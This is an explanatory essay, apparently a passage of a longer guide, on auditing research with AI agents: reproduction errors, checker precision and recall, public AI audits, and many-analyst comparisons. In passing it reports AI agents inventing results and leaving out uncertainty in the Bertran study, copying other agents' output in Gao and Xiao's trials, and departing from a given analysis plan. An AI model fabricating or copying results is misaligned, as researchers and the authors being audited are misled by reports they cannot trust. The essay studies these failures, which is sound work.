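An agent can make a mistake and still produce a complete table and a confident summary, as Wu, Fu and colleagues found in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026). They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from a study of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The researchers could compare Claude's work with the original study's code and results, which Claude did not have.

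The researchers used Claude in three modes, from ordinary chat to one in which it worked on its own and chose the programming language. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In another nine it wrote and carried out a plan for analyzing three given outcomes, and in the last nine it followed the researchers' plan. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 produced results and one failed completely.

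The first outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The median came to 2.03 or 2.04 years across the runs, so an auditor who looked only at this number would have seen nearly perfect agreement. Other numbers did not agree:

| Quantity | Original study | Some of Claude's runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes in the analysis | 5,978 | 5,794 | An error at the boundary of a selection rule |
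| Hazard ratio for starting vision | 1.434 | 1.075 | One letter as the unit instead of five |
| Hazard ratio for starting vision | 1.434 | 1.219 to 1.329 | A variable that should have stayed out of the model |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.867 | Follow-up periods split into too many pieces |

The 184 eyes are missing because of a mistake like confusing "less than" with "at most". Claude made this mistake in all six runs in two of the modes when it planned its own analysis. An auditor who repeated the run to check the result would have got 5,794 every time and might have concluded that the paper's count was wrong.

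The hazard ratio of 1.075 looks like a serious mismatch but is harmless. A hazard ratio measures how much faster an event occurs when some characteristic changes. In the original study, eyes that started with five more letters of vision reached the target at a rate 43% higher. Claude reported the increase for a single letter, and five letters multiply it five times:

1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 = 1.44

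which is practically the published value. Converting the units closes the gap, so the auditor can be sure of the cause.

The hazard ratios between 1.219 and 1.329 reflect a real mistake. Claude included the number of injections in the model, although the plan excluded it, in most cases with an explanation from the researchers. Four other runs made the same mistake and still got about 1.43, so a matching hazard ratio doesn't prove that the agent ran the right model.

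The worst run produced the most impressive-looking concordance, which measures how well a model predicts which of two eyes will reach an outcome first (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Claude's program had split the follow-up data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. The same run reversed another result, and Claude wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with keeping good vision for a shorter time. Wu and colleagues traced the reversal to the code, but checking the number of rows would have been the quickest way to notice the error.

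Claude's written summaries usually reported its output accurately, so checking them against the log would have caught few of these errors. The auditor has to check the analysis that produced the output, including the number of observations after each exclusion, the variables in the model and the units.

When Wu and colleagues later tested the original study, they found that several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model. The study's code also treated two eyes of the same patient as if they belonged to different people. Claude's original runs left out the same checks as the study, so their agreement hid the omission. In a later round with explicit instructions, Claude ran one of the missing checks in 17 of 18 runs.

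### How much a mismatch should change the auditor's mind

If an auditor knows only that an agent's result differs from the published one, the probability that the finding is wrong depends on the share of findings that are wrong to begin with and how often the agent gets a mismatch on sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two.

Imagine 1,000 published findings, of which 10% contain an error that changes the conclusion. The agent gets a mismatch on 90% of the wrong findings. It also gets one on 20% of the sound findings, because of vague methods, software faults and its own mistakes. Then

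100 wrong findings × 0.90 = 90 mismatches

900 sound findings × 0.20 = 180 mismatches

and the probability that a finding with a mismatch is wrong is

90 / (90 + 180) = 1/3

Two out of three mismatches would involve sound findings, even though the agent catches nine in ten real errors. Sound findings are so numerous that, even at a modest error rate, false mismatches outnumber true ones.

These inputs are assumptions, and nobody knows the true share of wrong findings in most fields. Changing one at a time shows which of them matter:

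| Assumptions | Wrong findings with a mismatch | Sound findings with a mismatch | Chance that a mismatch means a wrong finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Agent gets a mismatch on every wrong finding | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| False mismatches fall from 20% to 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| False mismatches fall to 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| False mismatches fall to 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Only 2% of findings are wrong | 18 | 196 | 8% |
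| 30% of findings are wrong | 270 | 140 | 66% |

If an agent catches every error but still reports as many false mismatches on sound papers, the probability that a mismatch reflects a wrong finding rises by only three percentage points. Reducing the false mismatch rate to 5% doubles that probability. For an auditor who wants to rely on mismatches, an agent that repairs packages properly and follows the plan is therefore more useful than one that is slightly better at spotting errors.

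The auditor can get much of the same benefit by investigating each mismatch. Suppose correcting one suspected fault at a time explains away 90% of the 180 false mismatches and wrongly explains away 10% of the 90 real ones. That leaves 18 false mismatches and 81 real ones, so 82% of the unexplained mismatches reflect wrong findings. Running the agent again helps less, because it may make the same mistake each time, as Claude did with the 184 eyes.

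A missing package is much weaker evidence of a wrong finding than a mismatch is. In Xu and Yang's sample, 28% of papers had no package. Suppose sound findings lack one at that rate, and wrong findings lack one more often, say 40% of the time, because their authors are more likely to withhold files. Of the 1,000 findings, 40 wrong ones and 252 sound ones would then lack a package. The chance that a finding without a package is wrong would be 40 / 292, or about 14%, up from 10%.

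The assumption that 90% of wrong findings give a mismatch is also far too optimistic for a simple rerun, because the authors' code usually repeats their mistake. If a rerun gave a mismatch for only 10% of wrong findings and 5% of sound ones, then among 1,000 findings, 100 of them wrong, 90 wrong findings and 855 sound ones would match. A match would lower the chance that a finding is wrong only from 10% to 9.5% (90 / 945).

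## Searching papers for errors, and how often the flags are right

The authors' code usually repeats their mistakes, so an auditor has to look for the mistakes directly. An agent can read the paper, and sometimes the code and data, and write a list of flags, each of which gives the location of a suspected error and describes it. Someone then has to check which flags are right.

### What high recall costs the reader

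Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose 20 papers contain 10 real errors between them, and two checkers read all 20:

| | Cautious checker | Eager checker |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 8 | 90 |
| Real errors among them | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 2 | 81 |
| Real errors missed | 4 | 1 |
| Recall | 6 / 10 = 60% | 9 / 10 = 90% |
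| Precision | 6 / 8 = 75% | 9 / 90 = 10% |

If each flag takes 20 minutes to check, the cautious checker's list takes less than three hours and the eager checker's takes 30. A reader who spends the additional 27 hours finds three more errors. A reader who stops halfway through the longer list will probably have found four or five, fewer than the short list contains.

A checker could reach 100% recall by flagging every sentence. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that recall and false alarms also rise and fall together in real auditing agents, depending on how severe a problem must be before the agent flags it. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

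### Recall on known errors, 2025 to 2026

Early results were poor in both recall and precision. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Its makers checked the errors with the papers' authors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, a precision that amounts to about 16 flags for every known error it found. The other models scored close to zero. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again. Experts compared some of the models' mistakes to students' misunderstandings.

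In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) describe much faster progress since then. Their project used AI to produce 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, too many for people to check. To find out whether AI could check them, they wrote the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED) and a benchmark based on it.

CRED classifies errors in studies that estimate the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a law. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of a paper that claims to use census data and a particular regression method, and to find an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, so a good checker should be able to test all of them. CRED doesn't cover every possible error, so recall on the benchmark measures only the share of errors found among the kinds it lists. CRED's makers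 expect to revise it, as doctors revise the international classification of diseases.

The main test uses papers with one known error each. By February 2026 the best models found five in six of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found 99%. The lowest price for finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

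The 99% recall figure has no matching precision figure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an expert adjudicator to measure precision for an older model, Codex 5.5 at its high setting, which had the best recall when they chose it. A newer model with higher recall could produce more or fewer false alarms.

Results from astrophysics suggest that this gap matters. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested several models as reviewers of scientific code. They had to reject changes with planted defects, such as a flipped sign or a confusion of degrees and radians, and accept clean ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the model behind the 99%, rejected the most defective changes (46 of 47) but also the most clean ones (40 of 69), so its precision was 46 / 86, or 53%. In two of the 46 cases, it rejected the change for something other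 than the planted defect. Among the other models, the fewest defects caught was 31, and the fewest clean changes rejected was zero. Defects are probably rarer in practice. If only one change in ten were defective, the Bayes calculation used earlier for mismatches would put GPT-5.6 Sol's precision at about 16%.

Recall on CRED also falls when a paper contains more than one error. This is normal for at least the AI-written papers, since a scan of all 1,000 found at least one error in every paper. Even a moderate drop in recall would matter to an auditor who needs the full list of errors. A checker with a 99% chance of finding each error has a 95% chance of finding all five errors in a paper (0.99⁵). If the chance of finding each error is 80%, the chance of finding all five falls to 33%.

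Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the models' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to use in deciding when a person can skip the review. If the scores were well calibrated, 90% of the flags marked "90% confident" would be right, and an auditor could check only the doubtful ones.

### Planted errors and real ones

The easiest way to get papers with known errors is to plant the errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) used Claude to help draw up 62 types of error, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims, and put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. The models solved the first set at once, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text instead of inserting something false. In one paper, he cut the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

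Recall on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how difficult its maker chooses to make the errors. On Litvak's final set, the best system found 71 of the 100:

| System | Run in 2026 | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | June | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
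| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial services for reviewing papers. Systems that found more errors generally made more comments. For example, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found 41 more errors than Reviewer3 and made 387 more comments. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were right. He used a language model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand, so small differences between systems mean little.

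Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining all the systems raised the total to 93. Combining systems also makes the list of flags longer, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that combining models from different families adds more false alarms than repeating one model does.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration and its assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published the best one, so a careful reviewer would ask about the omission.

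Planted errors also make precision hard to measure, because papers already contain errors of their own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors in 30 documents that treats every other flag as a false alarm, even if it correctly identifies an error that was already there. Items assumed to be clean cause a similar problem. In the tests behind *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the agent correctly flagged several of them, for example where a data file and its description gave a column different names. Precision measured this way is too low, and a better figure requires people to judge each flag.

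Whether planted errors resemble those in disputed human work is doubtful. Litvak spread his errors evenly over the types, and nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, its recall is 55%. On papers where four errors in five are omissions, it is

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.34

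or 34%.

The Reinhart and Rogoff dispute suggests another difference between benchmark errors and contested findings. A checker with the spreadsheet might well have found the faulty averaging formula, which is much like a planted error. But the excluded years and the country weights mattered more, and a benchmark can't easily include such choices because experts disagree on whether they are errors. SPOT comes closer to human work, since real authors made its errors. Yet it contains only errors that somebody had noticed and that led to a correction or retraction, whereas researchers whose findings are contested usually stand by them.

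### A GPT-5 checker on 2,500 AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured precision on errors that authors had made themselves. They ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues. One model looked for mistakes, and a second removed those it considered false. Both were instructed to report only objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or text that contradicts a table, and to ignore experimental design. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 papers (99.2%), with an average of 4.7 per paper.

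The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers, each of which had at least one flag that might affect a result or its interpretation. They confirmed 263 of the flags, a precision of 83.2%. They were evaluating their own system, and precision might differ in papers without such a flag.

Many of the false alarms came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged a convergence rate as wrong, though it was correct in the original. Another false alarm involved a paper that used the letter Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol. The checker flagged this even though the paper defined Z clearly.

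Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. For example, one paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others were serious. In one case, the checker found a gap in the proof of a theorem about neural networks, and a human reviewer then constructed a counterexample that showed the theorem was false.

The human reviewers' judgments of which mistakes were substantive differed from the checker's. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the reviewers labeled 86 substantive and the checker labeled 76, with 62 in common. An auditor who read only the flags the checker marked as substantive would have missed 24 of the reviewers' 86.

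The checker's recall was lower than its precision. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes, six at a time, in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

Nearly every paper probably contains a mistake, since five in six flags are right. But the 99.2% includes papers whose only fault is a reference to the wrong equation. The headline of 程's article about SAI presents 99.2% as the share of top-journal papers that "have problems".

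### Flags in 3,460 economics articles

A checker that also has the data and code can recalculate the numbers. Schwartz and colleagues did this in September 2026 for 4,452 replication packages from the five leading general economics journals. Their workflow has a language model rerun the calculations, compare the results with the published ones and test how sensitive the results are. It flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix for 3,460 of the packages (78%).

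The 78% figure includes every article in which the workflow flagged anything, so a rounding slip in an appendix table has the same weight as a wrong main result. It also counts flags whether or not people confirmed them. Schwartz and colleagues treat the comparison partly as a check on whether the workflow understood the original code, so some discrepancies may be the workflow's own mistakes. They describe the work as ongoing and the appendix values as less complete than the rest.

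Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models and so benefits from evidence that they can do such work. The paper discloses this and states that Anthropic doesn't endorse the results.

Human teams checked a smaller set of 110 economics and political science studies and found coding errors in about 25% of them, excluding minor faults such as missing software or broken paths (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*). The gap between 25% and 78% could come from errors that people missed, discrepancies that don't matter, or false alarms. We can't tell from the two totals how much each contributes.

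The sensitivity test removes a single unit, such as a person, firm or country, and estimates the result again. In 963 of 1,908 articles, this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. In the invented tutoring study, where the estimate is 2.0, a change that large would mean that removing one pupil moved the estimate below 0 or above 4.0, and the result would be fragile.

The count is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes an article if any of its reported estimates moves that far. An estimate close to zero does so easily. If the effect of a pupil's age is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.8, a change to 0.12 is an increase of 140% and has no practical meaning. Articles also report many estimates. If each of 100 estimates had a 1% chance of such a change, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

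1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63%. The test tells an auditor more when it concerns the one estimate that supports the disputed claim.

In a smaller exercise for *The Economist*, the company behind Refine.ink checked 100 papers that the same five journals had recently accepted. Cowen (2026) quotes the magazine's report in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person looked over the serious errors. The review produced 4,158 flags, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. That is about 416 flags for each paper with a grave error, or almost 70 hours of reading at ten minutes a flag. Many of the other flags may well be correct, but they concern matters such as interpretation or text that doesn't match its table.

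For comparison, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's checker found at least one severe error in 842 of their 1,000 AI-written papers. *The Economist* warns against comparing the two exercises directly, since the checkers and their definitions of a serious error differ.

### When a public flag is wrong

A false alarm wastes the auditor's time, and if the list of errors is public, it also burdens the paper's author. In November 2026, a post from Casey Handmer's account on X announced nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers, found with Claude Opus 5.5. The accompanying website listed 872. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of these were mistakes by Claude that experts could spot quickly.

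The first item on the list concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. The website flagged the claim that the paper's simulations agree with observations. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, judged the claim perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. He found that the website's "correct" version relied too heavily on one calibration method that researchers in the field generally avoid using alone.

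Torrey looked at only a few items, on papers he knew, so his review doesn't give an error rate for the whole list. Durrett also points out that most of the 50,000 papers described in the post as audited got only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and retractions. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that Claude checked in more detail.

Public audits can also target particular people. In October 2026, an AI audit of 138 papers linked to the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose work on inequality and wealth taxes is politically disputed, appeared online. It listed 2,035 problems and classified 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number. According to *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra first audited each paper separately. A third agent then tried to refute every flag, discarded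 those it refuted, and looked for problems that both auditors had missed.

This is more careful than a single pass, but the description mentions no check by a person. Problems the third agent found itself also seem to have had no second check. According to the audit, 97% of the more serious errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim. That share may be high partly because the grading ranked problems by how far they undermine the claim, so an error that made the claim look too weak could easily rank lower.

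The audit drew public reactions before its findings had been confirmed. Cowen, an economist with a widely read blog, wrote on the day he linked to it that "we need a radical revaluation of this work". The next morning, EconoTimes covered the audit in *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026), which highlighted a challenge to a revenue estimate for a proposed British wealth tax. Cowen's statement that 69% of papers "have at least one" directly follows the count of serious problems and seems to refer to those, but EconoTimes reported that 69% had at least one issue of any kind.

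Nobody has published a precision figure for this audit. If its precision matched the GPT-5 checker's 83.2%, about 340 of the 2,035 flags would be wrong. The authors would have to check every flag to find the wrong ones, which would take more than 1,000 hours at half an hour each. Readers who see only the totals can't tell which flags are wrong.

An auditor therefore needs more confidence to publish a flag than to decide what to examine next. If a false public accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, publishing is worthwhile only when the flag is more than 90% likely to be right. The model's own confidence score can't establish that, because such scores were poorly calibrated on CRED.

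Asking a paper's authors first is an easy way to remove many false flags, because authors can often settle in one sentence what an agent has to guess, such as which code stands for which party. SPOT's makers confirmed its errors with the papers' authors before using them to grade models. To protect authors, Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased their published examples, giving the conference, year and topic but not the title, and they advise readers to treat every flag as a possible mistake until a person has verified it.

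Authors have an interest in denying errors, and some won't answer. The auditor can set a deadline and print any reply beside the flag, so that silence doesn't block publication. Sending out hundreds of unchecked flags would only pass the checking on to the authors, so someone should confirm the serious ones first. A reply can be useful even if the authors reject most of the criticism. Reinhart and Rogoff's reply, for example, let readers separate the plain mistake from the disagreement about method.

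## How far defensible analyses of the same data differ

A finding that reproduces exactly can still be disputed, often because analysts disagree about the specification. Rerunning the analysis could not settle which years Reinhart and Rogoff should have included or how they should have weighted the countries. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the result depends on choices that reasonable analysts make differently.

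### Two choices, opposite answers

Take the claim that immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and suppose that an auditor has survey results from three invented countries in two years:

| Country | Immigrants, year 1 | Support, year 1 | Immigrants, year 2 | Support, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 62% | 6% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 68% | 12% | 66% |
| C | 16% | 74% | 18% | 72% |

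One analyst fits a single regression to all six observations. Countries with a higher immigrant share have higher support, so the fitted line rises by 0.92 points of support for each additional percentage point of immigrant share. Another analyst adds country fixed effects, which remove the stable differences between countries, leaving only changes within each country. In every country the immigrant share rose by 2 points and support fell by 2, so the coefficient is −2 / 2 = −1.

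Both analyses are defensible and reproduce perfectly from their own code, but either could be wrong. Country C may be richer or have an older welfare state, which would explain its high support and mislead the first analyst. A recession that lowered support everywhere between the two surveys would mislead the second.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. Six questions measured support for government provision in areas such as pensions, health care and jobs. The teams could measure immigration as a stock (immigrants' share of the population) or as a flow (the net change in that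 share).

Each team first reproduced a published study of the hypothesis, then submitted a plan for its own test and carried it out. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of their results, so teams had little reason to hunt for an effect.

The 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. About 25% were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams judged stock and flow separately, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. Greater expertise didn't bring the teams closer together. Breznau and colleagues catalogued the decisions behind every estimate, but research design explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and 95.2% remained unexplained even after they added the researchers' characteristics.

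Critics think these figures make the disagreement look larger than it was. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the estimates put the effect of a one-unit increase in immigration between −0.037 and 0.037 standard deviations of support. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even an estimate that small can be statistically significant. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, concede that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They add that the teams themselves relied heavily on significance, which predicted a team's conclusion better than any other variable in the study.

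Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams weren't testing a single hypothesis. He argues that the results should vary because stock differs from flow, and pensions differ from jobs. He also notes that the published study had mostly found no effect, and that most of the teams' estimates confirm this. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to see how much results vary in a situation social scientists often face, where they have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

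The teams nearly agree that these data don't show a large effect of immigration on support, but they disagree about the direction of the effect. An auditor therefore needs to know which claim is in dispute. A one-word verdict of "supported" or "rejected" would hide the point on which the teams agree.

### The same task for Claude Code and Codex

In June 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, gave coding agents the same hypothesis and data. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each, with neutral instructions to design a test, carry it out and write a conclusion. (They also tried leading prompts, which changed the conclusions far more than the estimates.)

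Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359. The 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors) included zero for 76.8% of Claude Code's estimates, 60.8% of Codex's and 58.5% of the human teams'. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs ended with the conclusion that the data supported the hypothesis.

Overall, the agents reached roughly the same results as the people had. Some of that agreement may come from the agents looking up the 73-team study's findings, since the study is well known and they could search the web during this task.

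Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the agents had analyzed the data the same way, by comparing specifications on 174 possible choices. They measured similarity as the number of choices two specifications share divided by the number that appear in either. If each makes 12 choices and they share 8, the similarity is 8 / 16 = 0.5. The human specifications came from a sample of 20 teams.

| Specifications compared | Median similarity |
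|---|---|
| Codex with Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |
| Claude Code with Claude Code | About 0.45 |
| Human with human | About 0.45 |
| Human with Codex | 0.45 |
| Human with Claude Code | 0.38 |

Rival companies built Claude Code and Codex, yet the two agents' analyses resemble each other more than either agent's resemble the human ones. Only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams. All 40 agent plans compared alternative sources of immigration data, which none of the human plans did. A quarter of the human teams, but only one of the 40 agent runs, used a multilevel model that treats each country in each year as a separate group.

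Claude Code's main specification put stock and flow in the same regression, while Codex and all the sampled human teams put them in separate regressions.

A single agent run tried a wider range of analytical choices than a single human team, but repeated runs of the same agent were collectively less diverse than the human teams. The agents also tried fewer distinct specifications than their number of estimates suggests. The largest group of specifications with identical choices contained 18 from Claude Code and 17 from Codex, but only 3 from the human teams. Most of the agents' duplicates were robustness checks on one preferred specification.

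### Thousands of AI analyses, with the unsound ones removed

A fair measure of defensible disagreement has to exclude faulty work. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, a study from February 2026, did this for 4,946 runs. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and two open Qwen3 models) and three questions:

- Do football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players?
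- Does AI assistance make programmers take longer over a task?
- Among American voters, do people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely?

Each run had to estimate a quantity the researchers had chosen in advance, such as the difference in the probability of a red card. This answers Engzell's objection, because the results can't differ just because the runs estimated different quantities.

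An AI auditor then read the complete record of every run, including the code and its output. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty. The other 3,303 runs (67%) passed. Under the neutral prompt, the auditor rejected 5% of Sonnet 4.5's runs and 19% to 29% of the runs from each of the other models. The auditor was also Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have been more likely to accept analyses that resembled its own.

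Even among the runs that passed, estimates on the television question ranged from negative to positive, and on all three questions some runs supported the hypothesis while others didn't. Some of this disagreement reflects the prompts, because four of the five that Bertran and colleagues used took a side on the hypothesis or asked for supporting results.

In a 2018 project, 29 human teams analysed the same referee data and also disagreed. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference between players. Bertran and colleagues report the same kind of dispersion among their agents, but caution that agents and people may produce it through different analytical choices.

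In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou recorded both the analyses that agents tried and the ones they reported. The agents, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, studied four questions: immigration and welfare support, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Forty agents worked on each question, half with one prior belief and half with the opposite one. Each agent fitted 100 specifications and chose one to report, which gave 160 reports.

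Codex with GPT-5.4 reviewed a summary of each report for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and 137 of the 160 (86%) passed. People with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed 40 of the reports, three people to each, without knowing that an AI had written them. A majority approved 31 (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40, and the human reviewers often disagreed among themselves, so whether an analysis is sound is itself partly a matter of opinion. The reviewers did not see the code. A separate agent had checked the scripts, but an error in the data cleaning could still have gone unnoticed.

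For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added 20 neutral agents and kept all 4,392 specifications that passed the AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The choice between stock and flow mattered most. With the other choices held constant, using the stock of immigrants cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using the flow multiplied them by about five. Country fixed effects also made a positive estimate less likely, and pooling the countries made it more likely. This pattern matches the invented example but is much weaker.

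A statistical program predicted the sign of an estimate well from the description of its specification. Given a random pair of one positive and one negative estimate, it correctly told which was which 92% of the time. In the human study, by contrast, the recorded decisions explained almost nothing. But predicting a sign is easier than predicting a size, and the test seems to have split specifications from the same run between the training and test data, so the program may have trained on near-copies of those it was tested on.

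The central 95% of the agents' estimates spanned 0.040, while the average confidence interval of a single specification was 0.014 wide. In this case, the choice of analysis created almost three times as much uncertainty as sampling error.

### Where the human results fall among the agents'

Miao and colleagues also used the agents' specifications to judge how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value is

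m = 2 × the smaller of two shares: the specifications with a result at least as low as the reported one, and those with a result at least as high

One human team reported a strongly negative effect, with an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero. About 66 of the agents' 4,392 specifications gave an estimate at least that many standard errors below zero, so m is 2 × 66 / 4,392, or 0.03. The p-value is close to zero, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the team's result, but few other analyses produce anything similar.

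If people chose their specifications at random from the agents' collection, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. Of the 897 specifications from 42 human teams, 13.5% had an m-value that low. The share was 40% among the human teams' statistically significant results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

Miao and colleagues interpret this as substantial selective reporting by people. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if human researchers had considered reasonable analyses that the agents never tried. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents didn't use. Rebuilding the collection with Codex and GPT-5.4 left 93% of the classifications (m below 0.05 or not) unchanged, so the result isn't specific to one agent, but it could still come from a tendency that both agents share.

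### A hundred runs that agree

Shared habits also limit what an auditor can learn when runs agree. If 100 runs of an agent all support a finding, it is tempting to count them as 100 opinions. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent estimates a set of equally correlated ones is worth. For n estimates whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

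If the correlation between any two runs is r, 100 runs are equivalent to about 9 independent runs when r is 0.1, and about 2 when r is 0.5. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 1 / r.

Nobody has measured r for these agents, and the similarity scores above measure something else. But r is clearly not zero, because Claude repeated the same mistake across runs of the eye-treatment study.

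Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, show how little information running many agents can add. They had 150 Claude Code agents (100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6) test six hypotheses about trading in a large American share fund from 2015 to 2024. For the hypothesis about yearly growth in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether the agent measured volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. The 150 agents therefore gave, in effect, two answers, and the close agreement within each group is no evidence about which measure is right.

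The Sonnet and Opus agents also consistently favored different approaches, so an auditor who uses only one of them sees less disagreement than exists. All the agents together explored fewer approaches than human teams did on a similar task.

Agents can also agree because they copy one another. Gao and Xiao gave the agents written reviews of their work by other AI agents, and the spread of their results hardly changed. They then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, and the spread collapsed, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. In early trials without separate workspaces, some agents found other agents' output and copied it. An auditor who reports that many runs agree should also say whether the agents could see each other's work.

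Using models from different companies is better than repeating one model, but Claude Code and Codex were still closer to each other than to people. Human researchers aren't fully independent either, as they learn from the same textbooks. However, one of the 73 human teams tested the survey questions, decided that they couldn't support a reliable test, and ran no further analysis. The agents in Miao and colleagues' study could not give that answer. An agent that has to fit 100 specifications will always produce 100 estimates, so repeated runs can't show that there should have been none.

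Disagreement between agents is easier to interpret than agreement. If two sound analyses of the same data give opposite signs, the answer depends on a choice made in the analysis, however similar the agents are.

### What a visible spread adds

The same problem is worse with a single human analysis. Someone who had read only one of the 73 teams' results could not have known that other teams had found the opposite. It took 161 researchers to find that out, while Miao and colleagues spent about $1.68 per agent run and about $100 on the immigration question. Readers learn more from even an incomplete set of alternatives than from one estimate, provided that the auditor reports all of them.

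Reanalysis can also strengthen a finding. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the referee project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team hadn't written down made little difference.

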